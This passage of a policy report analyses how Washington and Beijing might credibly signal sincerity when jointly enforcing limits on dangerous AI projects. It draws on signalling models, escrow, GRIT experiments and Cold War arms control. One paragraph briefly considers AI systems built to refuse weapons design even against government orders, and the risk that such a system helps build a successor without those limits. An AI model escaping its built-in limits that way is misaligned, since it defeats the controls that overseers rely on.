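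They also find one case in which tying hands reveals whether a state is aggressive. An aggressive state may fear losing its advantage if it doesn't use it. If that loss would be worse than war, and the penalty exceeds the prize plus the cost of war (120 in this example), the aggressive state will refuse to tie its hands and will accept immediate war instead. The signal then separates the types perfectly, but if the state is aggressive, the rival learns this by fighting it.

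Ordinary audience costs are very unlikely to match a prize of this size. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, particularly if the country gained by it. Foreign governments normally punish a broken promise by refusing to cooperate later, but that would matter little to a state that no longer needed their cooperation. Patell and Guest think some cost would remain, since a country might prefer leading a prosperous world to ruling a resentful one, but they do not expect it to be enough.

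With reducible costs, too, the deposit must be at least as large as the prize. Their advantage is that the state has already handed over the money, so the penalty does not depend on angry voters or on foreign governments with leverage.

### Power shift and type shift

Patell and Guest name two difficulties behind these results. The power shift problem is that a signal sent today must still hold once the state is far stronger. Yoder raises the same doubt about the good behaviour of any rising state. A penalty that looks severe now may also look small to a country that AI has made many times richer.

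The type shift problem is that a state's intentions can change. New leaders take office, and existing ones may become more ambitious once they can achieve more. In standard signalling models, including Kydd's, each state's type is fixed for the whole game.

In an appendix, Patell and Guest suppose that a restrained state turns aggressive with probability p before it acquires its advantage. The rival loses V if it is dominated and c if it goes to war, so its expected loss from holding back is p × V. It holds back only if p is no greater than c/V. In the example, c is 20 and V is 80, so a rival that saw more than a 25% chance of such a change would attack even a state that was sincere at the time.

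The appendix presents this as a way for the tying-hands solution to fail, but that does not quite follow. If the penalty is at least as large as the prize, it will still restrain a state that turns aggressive, because it was set high enough to restrain an aggressive state. The argument works if the new leaders value dominance more than anyone expected when the two sides set the penalty, or if they find a way to cancel it. Both are realistic fears, which suggests setting penalties well above the expected value of the prize and ensuring that later governments cannot cancel them.

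Reassurance is easier if the rival doubts the danger. Suppose it sees a 50% chance that AI can provide a decisive advantage, a 60% chance that the United States would then get it first, and a 50% chance that the United States would then exploit it. The combined probability is 15%, below the 25% at which war becomes worthwhile for the rival. Patell and Guest consider such uncertainty realistic and argue that modest measures could then be enough to keep a rival from attacking. A rival that expects to catch up also needs reassurance only for a limited time.

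### Escrow and foreclosure guarantees

In an escrow, an independent party holds assets and releases them on agreed conditions. In the version Patell and Guest describe, the United States would hand over money, computing power or other assets and lose them if it broke its commitment.

The hardest question is when to give the assets back. If the holder returned them on a fixed date, an aggressive United States could wait until the day after to break its word. Patell and Guest suggest placing a large number of AI chips in a country that the United States does not control, while American users keep using them remotely. The chips could stay there indefinitely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its word. The holder could also return the assets a set time after American AI reaches a certain level, which would give rivals time to negotiate or catch up.

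A deposit that Congress would approve today might also be too small to matter to a country with an AI-driven economy, so it might have to grow with the economy or consist of things that AI cannot make more plentiful, such as historical treasures. A state strong enough to overpower its rivals might take its property back, so the holder would need to be able to destroy the assets quickly. An attacker would then have to strike the rival and the holder at the same moment.

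Governments can also agree on penalties that take effect by default. Patell and Guest point to the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, under which any participant could report serious non-performance to the UN Security Council. UN sanctions would then return after a set period unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted.

A foreclosure guarantee removes the option of cheating instead of penalizing it. The United States could, for example, build only AI systems that cannot design overwhelming weapons or carry out devastating cyberattacks, or that would refuse to do so even if the government ordered it. If rivals could be certain of this, they would have no reason to fear those systems.

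Such certainty is far out of reach now. Nobody knows how to make an AI system refuse reliably. Rivals would have to verify that the systems they knew about had the promised limits and that no hidden systems existed, which might mean tracking computing power across the United States. A system that refused to design weapons could still make scientific discoveries that led to them. It could also help build a successor without the same limits, unless the guarantee passed from each generation to the next. Patell and Guest warn that a guarantee strong enough to persist across generations could make bad principles permanent as easily as good ones, and could stop developers from correcting a dangerous fault.

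Narrower guarantees are more practical. Patell and Guest discuss weapons that could fire only in response to an attack, an idea they take from Eric Drexler's writing in the 1980s. The operator would have an incentive to trick such a weapon into detecting an attack, and the enemy to hide one from it. A weapon that shuts down inside a forbidden area only has to determine its location, which is much easier.

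### What carries over to joint enforcement

The gains from cheating are usually smaller in joint enforcement. An insincere government faces a prisoner's dilemma in which it gets a payoff of 12 for cheating a partner that enforces and 10 for enforcing alongside it, so a penalty of more than 2 removes the temptation to cheat. Each government would need to put only a little more in escrow than a client is worth to its patron, rather than stake its future.

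Enforcement also happens repeatedly, so the loss of later cooperation can serve as the penalty. Suppose that after each operation there is a probability d of another one like it, and that a government which discovers cheating never cooperates again. An insincere government expects a total of 10/(1 − d) if it always enforces. If it cheats, it gets 12 now and 1 in every later operation. Enforcing is at least as good when

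10/(1 − d) ≥ 12 + d/(1 − d),

which means that d must be at least 2/11, or about 18%. That is not much to ask if both governments expect more dangerous projects to appear.

The calculation assumes that cheating is always detected. A foreign government can usually find out whether an export ban exists or a data centre has closed, but it is harder to tell whether officials are deliberately ignoring a reseller that breaks the ban. If only one in four cases of cheating were detected, d would have to be about 47%.

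Repetition also eases the type shift problem, because each operation provides new evidence about whoever is in power at the time. Patell and Guest similarly expect continuing diplomacy to renew old assurances.

The power shift problem remains, however, because enforcement could help one side win the AI race. Two governments that shut down everyone else's advanced projects would leave only their own running. Either could press for a definition of "dangerous" that covered its partner's friends but not its own. If an insincere government expected such an opportunity to be worth 100 instead of 12, d would have to be about 91% to keep it honest. The threat of losing its partner's help would also have little effect if it no longer expected to need that help.

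So a record of cooperation in minor cases should reassure either government about further minor cases, but much less about an operation that could decide who leads in AI. In those operations, it would probably be better to remove the opportunity to cheat than to rely on a penalty. One narrow, practical foreclosure guarantee would be for the two governments to destroy any seized chips in front of officials from both sides, so that neither could add them to its own data centres.

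Escrow would work better for enforcement than for restraint in one respect, because a modest deposit might be large enough. But someone would have to decide when a government had forfeited its deposit, which would again mean judging whether it had been unwilling or unable to act. If every failure were punished, sincere governments with weak agencies could lose their deposits, but excusing inability would encourage governments to claim it. It would be safer to make the deposit's return depend on specific acts that a government fully controls, such as issuing an order or opening its customs records.

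### Whether anyone punishes a broken promise

Tying hands requires an audience that will punish a government for breaking its word. Most research on audience costs concerns leaders who threaten to fight and then back down. *Commitment and Consistency in Audience Costs Theory* (Levy, McKoy, Poast and colleagues, 2015) argued that voters who value consistency should also punish a leader who promises to stay out of a conflict and then enters it. Its survey experiment found that Americans disapproved of a president who broke such a promise. Takei and Paolino failed to reproduce the finding in 2023, so the effect may depend on time and circumstances.

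The foreign government also has to notice that a leader would suffer politically at home. *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary* (Takei, Moon and Imada, 2026) surveyed 1,404 Americans and found that people in a threatened country do perceive audience costs in the country making the threat. The survey was about threats, so it is an assumption that Americans would see a Chinese promise to enforce the same way.

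Punishment can also come from abroad. Makito Takei, whose 2025 work on assurances Patell and Guest cite, surveyed 1,515 American adults about a future in which China or Japan announces a massive military build-up. Half also learned that the build-up departed from the country's earlier commitment to peace. This information lowered belief in China's future commitments by 0.40 points on a four-point scale, and the share who thought China likely to keep them fell by 18 percentage points. For Japan, an American ally, belief fell by only 0.16 points.

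In the same survey, learning of the broken commitment did not significantly reduce Americans' willingness to work with either government, although they believed its promises less. If Washington and Beijing reacted the same way, an insincere government could cheat, lose some credibility and keep most of the benefits of the partnership. The 18% calculation above assumes instead that a partner stops cooperating for good once it discovers cheating.

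A record of keeping promises does seem to help. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (2021), asked 1,028 American adults to imagine a crisis in which China demands the Senkaku/Diaoyu Islands and promises peaceful relations if the United States accepts. Some participants read that China had kept an earlier deal with Vietnam over other islands, while the rest read that it had made further demands after that deal. The scenario also varied whether China or the United States was militarily stronger in the region.

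A record of restraint raised the credibility of China's assurance by 0.34 points on a five-point scale and made participants about 13% less willing to resist the demand. Greater Chinese power lowered the assurance's credibility by 0.18 points, so a record of restraint could offset it. Both effects were small, and China's record explained only about 2% of the variation in people's answers. Takei adds that the scenario in which China broke its deal also described it bullying Vietnam, so participants may have been reacting to the bullying. His own survey avoided this problem by describing the same military build-up to everyone.

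The finding about power matters for a partnership in which one side is pulling ahead, because that side's promises would lose credibility just as its partner came to depend on them more. It also matters for the governments that host third-party projects. In *The Art of Coercion* (2025), Pauly examines efforts to stop nuclear programmes in South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran, and argues that coercion often fails because the target expects punishment even if it complies. More credible threats make this worse, because they make it harder for the target to believe a promise that it won't be punished. Libya shows why a target might worry. As Cebul and colleagues recount, before Muammar Gaddafi dismantled his nuclear programme, he sought and received assurances that the United States would not press for regime change. In 2011 the United States intervened militarily against his government. A host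 government that remembered this might keep a dangerous AI project as protection. The more forcefully Washington and Beijing acted together, the more they would need to convince it that they would take no further action once it closed the project.

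## Building trust through small reciprocal steps

A government that doubts its partner can limit its losses by splitting cooperation into steps. In his 1962 book *An Alternative to War or Surrender*, the American psychologist Charles Osgood based a strategy for ending the nuclear arms race on this idea. He called it GRIT, for "graduated reciprocation in tension reduction". One side announces small concessions, makes them without waiting for a deal, and invites the other to answer with concessions of its own.

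Osgood noticed that the United States and the Soviet Union answered each other's military moves promptly and in kind, and he hoped they would answer peaceful moves the same way. He wanted moves that were peaceful in themselves and easy for the other side to copy, according to *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961), a report on his talk to a Harvard disarmament group. One of his examples was making the American early warning system work in both directions to show that Washington did not intend to strike first.

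### Osgood's rules

In *Psycho-Social Dynamics and the Prospects for Mankind*, Osgood (1983) set out ten rules, four of which protect the side that moves first. It must keep enough nuclear weapons to retaliate, and enough conventional forces to answer a conventional attack on the same scale. It should take bigger risks only as the other side reciprocates, and otherwise continue with steps of about the same size. It should spread its steps across different fields and regions, which avoids weakening any one of them and leaves the opponent several ways to respond.

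Three more rules are meant to draw a response. The first mover must make its peaceful intent plain and must not mix concessions with threats, because Osgood thought each destroys the other's credibility. It should announce every step in advance as part of a deliberate policy, and it should not open with a large, sudden step, which an opponent might take for weakness. It should invite a response without specifying it, because a precise demand sounds like a threat and Osgood believed that nothing softens an opponent as much as reciprocating voluntarily.

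By following the last three rules, the first mover shows that its steps are genuine. It carries out each step on schedule even if the other side has promised nothing, continues for a long time even without an answer, and chooses steps that are easy to verify.

Suppose Washington followed these rules against the imaginary company that uses American and Chinese chips. It might announce that American cloud firms will close the company's accounts in two weeks, and invite Beijing to take a step of its own. The firms would close the accounts on schedule whatever Beijing said, and Washington would keep its most sensitive intelligence to itself. If Chinese cloud firms then closed the company's accounts too, Washington could make the American fund sell its stake.

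Osgood revised the rules over the years. The 1962 version, quoted in Clinton St. Quarterly (1987), also required that an opponent not be able to predict a step before it was announced. Sarah Bidgood, a specialist in nuclear nonproliferation, notes that a later version put much more emphasis on protecting the first mover if the other side defects. Neither list has a separate rule that a government should retaliate only in kind. The closest is the rule about answering conventional attacks on the same scale. Experimenters later added a measured response to cheating to GRIT.

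In *Unilateral Initiatives*, the sociologist Irving Louis Horowitz thought the approach wrongly treated a conflict of interests as a misunderstanding. He also expected resistance at home from groups such as arms factory workers, whose jobs depended on the Cold War. His first objection matters more for joint enforcement, because a government that preferred to protect a client would still want to do so after tensions eased.

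### GRIT against tit-for-tat

Tit-for-tat is a simpler strategy than GRIT for repeated games. A player cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's last move, so it rewards cooperation and punishes cheating in the next round. But once two tit-for-tat players are both cheating, they keep copying each other and the cheating continues. A GRIT player breaks this deadlock by announcing that it will cooperate and then doing so, though its partner can accept these concessions and give nothing back.

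Experiments by the psychologist Svenn Lindskold and others favoured GRIT. In *Inducing Cooperation by Groups and Individuals* (Lindskold and Collins, 1978), 32 groups and 32 individuals played 30 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma against a preprogrammed partner. The GRIT partner stated its general intentions, announced its choices and retaliated to some extent when a player exploited it. The other three partners used announcements to deceive, played tit-for-tat in silence, or cooperated half the time. Both groups and individuals cooperated most with the GRIT partner. In the last ten rounds all four partners cooperated every time, and GRIT's advantage disappeared near the end.

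Tit-for-tat was at a disadvantage in that experiment because it was used without communication. *Response to Strategy and Communication in an Arms Race-Disarmament Dilemma* (Betz, 1991) gave 80 people a partner that used either GRIT or tit-for-tat, with or without communication. GRIT still led to more cooperation than tit-for-tat, and it worked best with communication. Players also exploited GRIT more often, although they tried to deceive their partner less when the partner communicated. Betz concluded that GRIT might need changes to avoid exploitation.

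GRIT also worked on people who were not inclined to cooperate. Lindskold, Walters and Koutsourais (1983), in *Cooperators, Competitors, and Response to GRIT*, sorted 87 people into cooperators and competitors. Each person played ten rounds with a partner that cooperated half the time, then ten with a partner that used GRIT, tit-for-tat or unconditional cooperation. Both groups responded cooperatively only to GRIT. This is encouraging for a government that mainly wants to change its partner's behaviour. But a cooperative response is poor evidence of sincerity for a government trying to learn its partner's type, because competitive people respond that way too.

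The effects can also vanish quickly. *Transforming Competitive or Cooperative Climates* (Lindskold, Betz and Walters, 1986) reports two studies with 200 people in which carefully announced conciliation restored cooperation even after threats, insults or long unresponsiveness. When the partner in the second study started competing without saying anything, the players became highly competitive again.

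Patchen (1987), in *Strategies for Eliciting Cooperation from an Adversary*, reviewed laboratory experiments and studies of relations between states. Both kinds of evidence supported using reciprocity as the general policy and unilateral concessions to escape a deadlock. That seems the most sensible approach for governments too. But in the laboratory, experimenters controlled the partner that used GRIT and watched how real people responded, so the results show little about how well a government using GRIT could detect a partner that was biding its time.

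### How large the first step must be

As in Kydd's game, the first step has to be small enough for the first mover to risk and large enough to tempt an untrustworthy state to cheat.

Suppose Washington splits the operation against the company in two. It exposes a share x of the total stakes in the first step, and takes the second only if Beijing honours the first. Let p again be the probability that Beijing is sincere. If it is, both steps succeed and Washington gains g. If it is insincere and cheats at once, Washington loses only xl, where l is what it would lose by exposing everything. The first step is worth risking if pg is at least (1 − p)xl, which means

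x ≤ pg / ((1 − p)l).

An insincere Beijing has its own sum to do. For each unit of stake it gains e by exploiting Washington and m by honouring its promise. If it cheats on the first step, it gets xe. If it honours the first step and cheats on the second, it gets xm + (1 − x)e. It will cheat at once, and so reveal itself, if the first amount is at least as large as the second:

x ≥ e / (2e − m).

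With e = 5 and m = 1, the first step must cover at least 5/9 of the stakes, or about 0.56. Whether Washington can risk that much depends on how far it trusts Beijing. With g = 4 and l = 6, the results are:

| Probability that Beijing is sincere | Largest first step worth risking | Smallest step that exposes a cheat | Does a first step work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.44 | 0.56 | No |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.56 | Yes, between 0.56 and 0.67 |
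| 0.6 | 1.00 | 0.56 | Yes, though Washington could join outright |

Splitting the operation thus lowers the trust Washington needs from 0.6 to about 0.45. The method fails below that level. If Washington took a step of 0.44 when p was 0.4, Beijing would honour it whether or not it was sincere, so p would still be 0.4 and Washington would have no better reason to risk the rest.

This result is hard to reconcile with Osgood's advice to begin small, since more than half of the stakes is not a small step. It also makes more precise a warning from the scholar Nicholas Wheeler, which Bidgood cites, that GRIT does not ensure that a partner who behaves well on minor matters will do so when the stakes and the temptation are higher.

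Washington could accept a smaller first step if honouring it hurt an insincere partner. Suppose the step required Beijing to give up a client it secretly wanted to keep, so that an insincere Beijing would lose 5 per unit by honouring it instead of gaining 1. The minimum first step would fall from 0.56 to one third, which Washington could risk even at p = 0.4.

More steps would also help, but only if they shrink. With the original figures, an insincere partner gains nothing by waiting if each step is at most 80% of the one before. Three steps could then cover 0.41, 0.33 and 0.26 of the stakes, and the first would again be within Washington's limit at p = 0.4. In GRIT, by contrast, steps grow as the other side responds, which rewards an insincere partner for waiting. Once Beijing had honoured the first step, Washington would want to cover the remaining stakes in a single step, and an insincere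 Beijing that expected this would wait for it, so Washington would have to fix the schedule in advance and keep to it.

### Kennedy's steps in 1963

On 10 June 1963, less than eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy announced that the United States would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere and would not resume unless another country did. Five days later the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, welcomed the speech and said he had ordered a halt to the production of strategic bombers. Within ten days of the speech, negotiators agreed on a hotline between Washington and Moscow, and on 5 August the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning all but underground tests. Osgood considered this the one real trial of his strategy and judged the two sides' concessions roughly proportional.

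The exchange was probably not a deliberate trial of GRIT. Bidgood points out that Kennedy's papers list a copy of Osgood's book, which someone in Michigan had sent him. But his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, said that he had learned of GRIT only many years later and that Kennedy had planned no steps beyond the speech. The exchange had slowed by the autumn. According to the sociologist Amitai Etzioni, whose account Clinton St. Quarterly follows, West Germany objected, an election year was coming, and Moscow had begun offering its own initiatives, which Washington felt obliged to answer.

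The concessions revealed little about either side's intentions, because insincere governments could have made them too. Both governments could have resumed testing, and Moscow may have given up little by halting bomber production, since missiles were already replacing bombers. After the treaty, both moved their tests underground and tested more often than before, which led Scoville (1977) to call the treaty more an environmental measure than an arms control one.

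Fear of another crisis like Cuba explains the timing better than economic decline does, and the announcements help explain why the replies came so fast. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, adds a motive relevant to joint enforcement. He argues that the superpowers used arms control partly to contain challenges to their shared dominance that both feared could lead to war between them. If so, they cooperated in 1963 because they shared an interest in restraining others, and they needed little trust to do it. But France and China stayed outside the treaty and kept testing in the atmosphere.

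In May 1955, the United States and the Soviet Union were close to agreeing on the main terms of a disarmament treaty, but the talks collapsed. In *Cooperation Theory and Disarmament Negotiations in the 1950s*, Evangelista concludes from declassified documents that the United States did not want an agreement at the time. Soviet concessions could not have built trust with a government that preferred no deal.

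### Gorbachev's concessions, 1985–91

Mikhail Gorbachev began with a gesture much like Kennedy's. On 6 August 1985 the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons and invited the United States to do the same. Gorbachev extended the halt several times, as Osgood would have advised, but the United States kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed its own tests in February 1987.

Gorbachev's later steps were different in kind. He and President Reagan signed the INF Treaty on 8 December 1987. It banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and under it the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. In 1988 Gorbachev publicly promised to withdraw from Afghanistan, which *US-China Reassurance* (He, 2025) gives as an example of an irrevocable commitment. On 7 December 1988 Gorbachev told the United Nations that the Soviet armed forces would shrink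 by 500,000 within two years and that six tank divisions would leave East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary. When communist governments in Eastern Europe fell the following year, he did not send troops to save them.

Economic decline surely contributed. Gorbachev came to power as a reformer, and Nogee found in *Gorbachev's Arms Control Strategy* that the Soviet leader's need for domestic reform was closely tied to his need for foreign policy reform. Pressure also contributed, at least to the INF Treaty. In 1981 Reagan had proposed scrapping the longer-range missiles that the treaty would cover, and in 1983 NATO had begun deploying its own.

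Both explanations account better for why Gorbachev made concessions than for why the West came to believe him. The Soviet economy was already in trouble in 1985 and 1986, when the testing halt changed few minds in Washington. An insincere Soviet Union would have lost more from the later steps, because Moscow could restart tests within weeks but could not quickly rebuild 1,846 missiles or regain Eastern Europe. A government that only wanted to save money and recover its strength would also have had good reason to spare the tank divisions best placed to attack the West. Kydd treats these concessions as costly signals for much the same reason. This is a single case, and Gorbachev's domestic political reforms reassured Western governments at the same time, so nobody can say how much the concessions and the reforms each contributed.

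Gorbachev also accepted cuts that were far from equal, which removed an old obstacle. The two superpowers and the European members of NATO had all claimed to want fair agreements but defined equality differently. Vigil argues in *The Nuclear Arms Race in Europe* that this disagreement prolonged the arms race. Washington and Beijing would face a similar problem if each had to judge whether the other's concession matched its own. For example, they might have to compare an American fund's stake in a company with China's influence over the government that hosts it.

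The trust did not last. The United States left the INF Treaty in 2019, accusing Russia of violating it, and Russia announced in 2025 that it would no longer observe the treaty's limits.

### The nuclear initiatives of 1991

On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw and destroy all its nuclear artillery shells and its warheads for short-range land-based missiles, more than 2,000 weapons in total. It would also take tactical nuclear weapons off its surface ships and attack submarines. He called on the Soviet Union to do the same. Gorbachev responded on 5 October by announcing similar measures and a one-year halt to nuclear testing.

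This case is the closest of the three to GRIT. Bush announced his steps, did not make them depend on a Soviet promise, invited a response and kept the weapons that deterred an attack on the United States. But he began with a very large step and got an answer in eight days.

Trust built since 1987 made such a step less risky, but a shared danger explains its timing. Hard-liners had tried to overthrow Gorbachev in August, the Soviet Union was breaking up, and thousands of small nuclear weapons were spread across its republics. Both governments wanted them under secure control, and a bankrupt Soviet Union had little reason to keep paying for them. Even an insincere Soviet government would have wanted to keep its warheads from breakaway republics and rebellious officers, so its reply was only modest evidence of goodwill. Neither side's pledge provided for inspections, and outsiders couldn't be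 sure how fully Moscow carried out its own.

Large unilateral steps against a terrorist group's AI model might bring an equally fast response, but the reason for that speed would also make the response weak evidence of sincerity.

### Two ladders for Washington and Beijing

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, describe a path from today's relations to a global halt. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that considers superintelligence an extinction risk. They offer the path as a hypothetical scenario and do not recommend it. Four stages lead up to the agreement:

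1. The US and Chinese leaders issue a joint declaration. They promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids, and both countries begin tracking chips and researching verification.
2. They set up secure channels, exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential AI systems, including the location of data centres, and notify each other before large training runs.
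3. They negotiate limits on training and test ways of checking how each side uses its chips.
4. The agreement takes effect. It bans training runs above 10^24 calculations, requires approval for those above 10^22, and puts any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips under monitoring.

Two later stages cover preparing for superintelligence and building it safely.

This ladder has a weakness as a test of sincerity, because its first two stages put little at risk compared with the fourth. If they cover a tenth of the stakes, then by the step-size calculation above, an insincere government would get 0.5 by cheating on them and 4.6 by honouring them and cheating afterwards, so it would honour both. Joint action against third parties begins only with the agreement itself, and by then neither government would have seen the other give up a client.

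Scher and colleagues could fairly reply that they assume mutual distrust and base the agreement on inspections, intelligence and monitored chips rather than trust. On that view, the early stages exist to develop verification methods, which a government can do without learning whether its partner is sincere. This is the better argument for proceeding in stages, and it makes the third stage, where the two sides try out verification on each other, much more important than the opening declaration.

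*Toward A 'Reassurance Spiral' in US-China Relations* (Freeman, 2025) proposes something closer to GRIT. Each government would begin with unilateral steps that are politically easy at home, and the other's responses would make harder steps possible. Washington might restate its support for a peaceful resolution over Taiwan, and Beijing might show more willingness to use military hotlines. Freeman expects that the stronger side will have to go first, and notes that in tense periods China has usually preferred to react to American initiatives.

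Freeman rates each step as low, moderate or high in cost, and lists steps on AI for both governments. Seeking an agreement on military uses of AI would be costly for Washington, because large majorities in Congress support export controls on AI and critics would accuse the president of weakness. Joining talks on the subject would be a low-cost step for Beijing. The November 2026 understanding on military decisions still revealed little about either government, because Presidents Biden and Xi had already reached a similar one in 2024, when they agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

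These ratings measure what a step costs the government that takes it, not what it would cost an insincere government. Freeman says most of the cheaper steps require little more than statements by leaders. He recommends a similar sequence, from public commitments to restraint, then norms and finally formal arrangements. The opening statements are cheap talk, though they can give officials on both sides some political cover.

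### Whether there is time for a ladder

The historical exchanges moved at different speeds. Kennedy's lasted about five months, Gorbachev's took more than three years from the testing halt to his speech at the United Nations, and Bush had his answer in eight days.

Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped advanced AI development alone, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the two countries stopped together without enforcing the halt elsewhere, a third party would probably catch up within a couple of years. If the two governments built trust as slowly as Gorbachev did, the projects they meant to stop would succeed before they had finished. Scher and colleagues add that delay makes enforcement harder because chips spread and more suppliers appear.

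Rapid progress also gives an insincere partner more reason to wait before cheating. Suppose that by the second step, exploiting the other side has become twice as valuable, while the gain from cooperation has stayed the same. The smallest first step that exposes an insincere partner then rises from 0.56 to 0.71. At p = 0.5 Washington can risk only 0.67, so it can no longer take a large enough first step, as it could when the stakes were stable.

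A long series of small steps therefore looks unsuited to AI. Two or three large ones might still work if officials prepare them in advance. Governments can order cloud firms to close accounts or chipmakers to stop shipments within days, but checking that a partner has done the same usually takes longer. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues gives some idea of the speed required. It would allow a government 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint, five days to explain itself, and 24 hours to admit inspectors to a suspected site.

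## Why honest signals are doubted or misread

States seem to find it easier to convince each other that they will fight than that they will cooperate. Yoder explains why by comparing reassurance with coercive bargaining, in which a state tries to win concessions by showing how much it would risk to get its way. A bargaining government wants its goals to look less compatible with its opponent's than they are, while an insincere government offering reassurance wants them to look more compatible.

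Joint enforcement would involve threats and reassurance at the same time. Washington might threaten a government that hosts a dangerous AI project while trying to reassure Beijing, and Beijing would see the threats too.

### Rising states

Growing power weakens a state's reassurances, since an insincere state may only be waiting until it is stronger. But growing power also makes threats more believable, because a rising state that is willing to fight now will be even more willing once it has more power.

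Americans have long read China's conduct with this in mind. Deng Xiaoping advised China to hide its capabilities and bide its time, but also to "do something". The Asan Forum's *Deciphering China's Intentions* argues that this contradictory wording gave future leaders as much flexibility as possible, and so revealed little about what they would do. One letter in a scholarly debate over China's aims, carried by ChinaMed (2026), argues that Beijing's tolerance for risk has risen with its capabilities, even if its aims have not changed. If Beijing shut down a reseller of AI chips, American officials would wonder whether it would do so again once it had less to fear from American pressure.

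Chinese officials could ask the same about the United States, which leads in AI. Yoder points out that a declining state's intentions usually cause less worry, partly because it already showed what it wanted when it was strongest. This would do little to reassure Beijing if AI is about to make the United States stronger than it has ever been.

Yoder suggests that a rising state would gain less from pretence if the other side hedged, or imposed some limited containment however well the rising state behaved. In an earlier example, trust was worth 8 to an insincere government and 5 to a sincere one, so no signal that cost both the same could separate them. If permanent chip controls cut those figures to 3 and 4, only the sincere government would send a signal costing 3.5. But if the controls hurt a sincere China just as much as an insincere one, they would make cooperation less attractive without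 helping to tell the two apart.

### What honesty costs

A state that means its threats can often show this with little sacrifice, by making it harder for itself to back down or by paying for troops it would need anyway if war came.

Reassuring a rival tends to put an honest state at greater risk. If it cuts its forces to reassure one rival, it also becomes weaker against all the others. Inspections that prove it is keeping an arms control agreement may reveal its weaknesses. Honest states may therefore send only weak signals, which dishonest states can easily copy.

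Enforcement against third parties partly avoids this problem, because a government that acts also removes a danger to itself. In the earlier example, an imaginary company trains a dangerous model on American and Chinese chips. Suppose Beijing could stop it by closing its cloud accounts, losing 4 in business, and a sincere Beijing would value ending the project at 3. A sincere Beijing would then lose only 1 overall, while an insincere Beijing that valued the project's survival at 3 would lose 7. But if an insincere Beijing also feared the model, both types would close the accounts, and Washington would not learn which type it faced.

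Giving Beijing a list of the company's suppliers would be a permanent loss for Washington, because Beijing would still have the list after the operation, whether or not it had helped.

### Which motive produced the action

Yoder's other barrier to reassurance is that one action can serve several purposes. China's push to control the South China Sea might be about natural resources, regional military power, control of shipping or national identity. The United States cares much more about shipping and the military balance than about the islands. If China wanted to control shipping, it would therefore have reason to say its claims were about identity. Nazi Germany similarly presented its expansion in the 1930s as the reunification of ethnic Germans.

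In coercive bargaining, governments gain by being honest about their priorities, because they want concessions on the issues they value most. In the 1960s the United States acknowledged it would back down over Czechoslovakia, which made its commitment to Berlin more believable.

In joint enforcement, closing a dangerous project might also remove a competitor, weaken the other side's suppliers or discipline the host government.

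Refusals are ambiguous too. In the late nineteenth century, the United States and Britain had several disputes in the Western Hemisphere that mattered far more to Washington than to London. Once these were settled in America's favour, the two countries turned out to agree on most of the broader issues they both cared about. Beijing might likewise refuse to press a friendly government over one laboratory because it values the friendship, but still be willing to act elsewhere.

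Yoder compares the problem to an algebraic expression with more than one unknown. More cases would help identify the motive, just as more equations help solve for the unknowns. If Beijing acted against a competitor of Chinese firms, one of their customers and a company with no connection to China, fear of dangerous AI would explain all three actions better than commercial advantage would.

### A misread action, round by round

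An honest action can also fail to reassure if the other side mistakes it for cheating. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024), in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, model two players who take turns moving first. The second player observes the first player's move, sometimes incorrectly, before choosing its own.

Suppose each government gets 1 if both enforce and nothing if both cheat. A government loses 1 if it enforces alone and gets 0.5 if it cheats alone. An insincere government always cheats. Each government begins 80% confident that the other is sincere, and the second government has a 10% chance of mistaking enforcement for cheating.

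With a sincere partner, a government that enforces first gets an average of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.8. With an insincere partner, it loses 1. If it cheats, its partner cheats too and the government gets nothing. The government therefore gains from enforcing first only if it is at least 56% confident that its partner is sincere.

In the first round, Washington enforces, but one shipment slips through and Beijing concludes that Washington cheated. Out of 100 governments like Washington, 20 would be insincere and cheat, and another 8 would be sincere but appear to have cheated. Beijing's confidence that Washington is sincere therefore falls to 8/28, or 29%, and Beijing cheats in response. In the second round, Beijing acts first and cheats again.

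Washington sees Beijing cheat but does not know that Beijing misread the first round, only that it may have. Out of 100 governments like Beijing, about 35 would appear to cheat. Of these, 20 would be insincere, 8 would be sincere but would have misread Washington, and about 7 would have enforced but been misread by Washington. Washington's confidence that Beijing is sincere therefore falls to 43% (15 of 35), below the 56% it needs to enforce, so it cheats in the third round, as Beijing expected. The two governments never enforce again, although both are sincere.

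Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove that this trap disappears if both sides can see when a misreading has occurred. Washington would then know why Beijing had held back and would keep enforcing until Beijing saw its actions correctly, so two sincere players would eventually cooperate. But the two governments would need evidence that both could check, because an insincere Beijing could invent a misreading as an excuse.

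If each side knows only the other's latest action, and not how the conflict began, conflict comes and goes in cycles instead of becoming permanent. With the same figures, a government that sees cheating is 29% confident that its partner is sincere if this happens in the first round, 43% in the second, 52% in the third and 58% in the fourth. Confidence is higher in later rounds because there have been more chances for an accident to start the conflict. In the fifth round, whoever acts first tries enforcing again. Acemoglu and Wolitzky see a similar pattern in Colombia, where Liberals and Conservatives fought repeated civil wars from 1851, with periods of peace in between.

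Better information reduces cheating between sincere governments less than one might expect. If the risk of misreading fell from 10% to 1%, apparent cheating would be stronger evidence of bad intentions, so the governments would restart cooperation every 30 rounds instead of every four. As a result, the share of rounds in which at least one of two sincere governments cheated would fall only from about 23% to 14%. Kydd expected conflicts between states that both want only security to be a small share of all conflicts, especially as information improves. Acemoglu and Wolitzky accept this for a single encounter, but not for a long relationship in which both sides have short memories.

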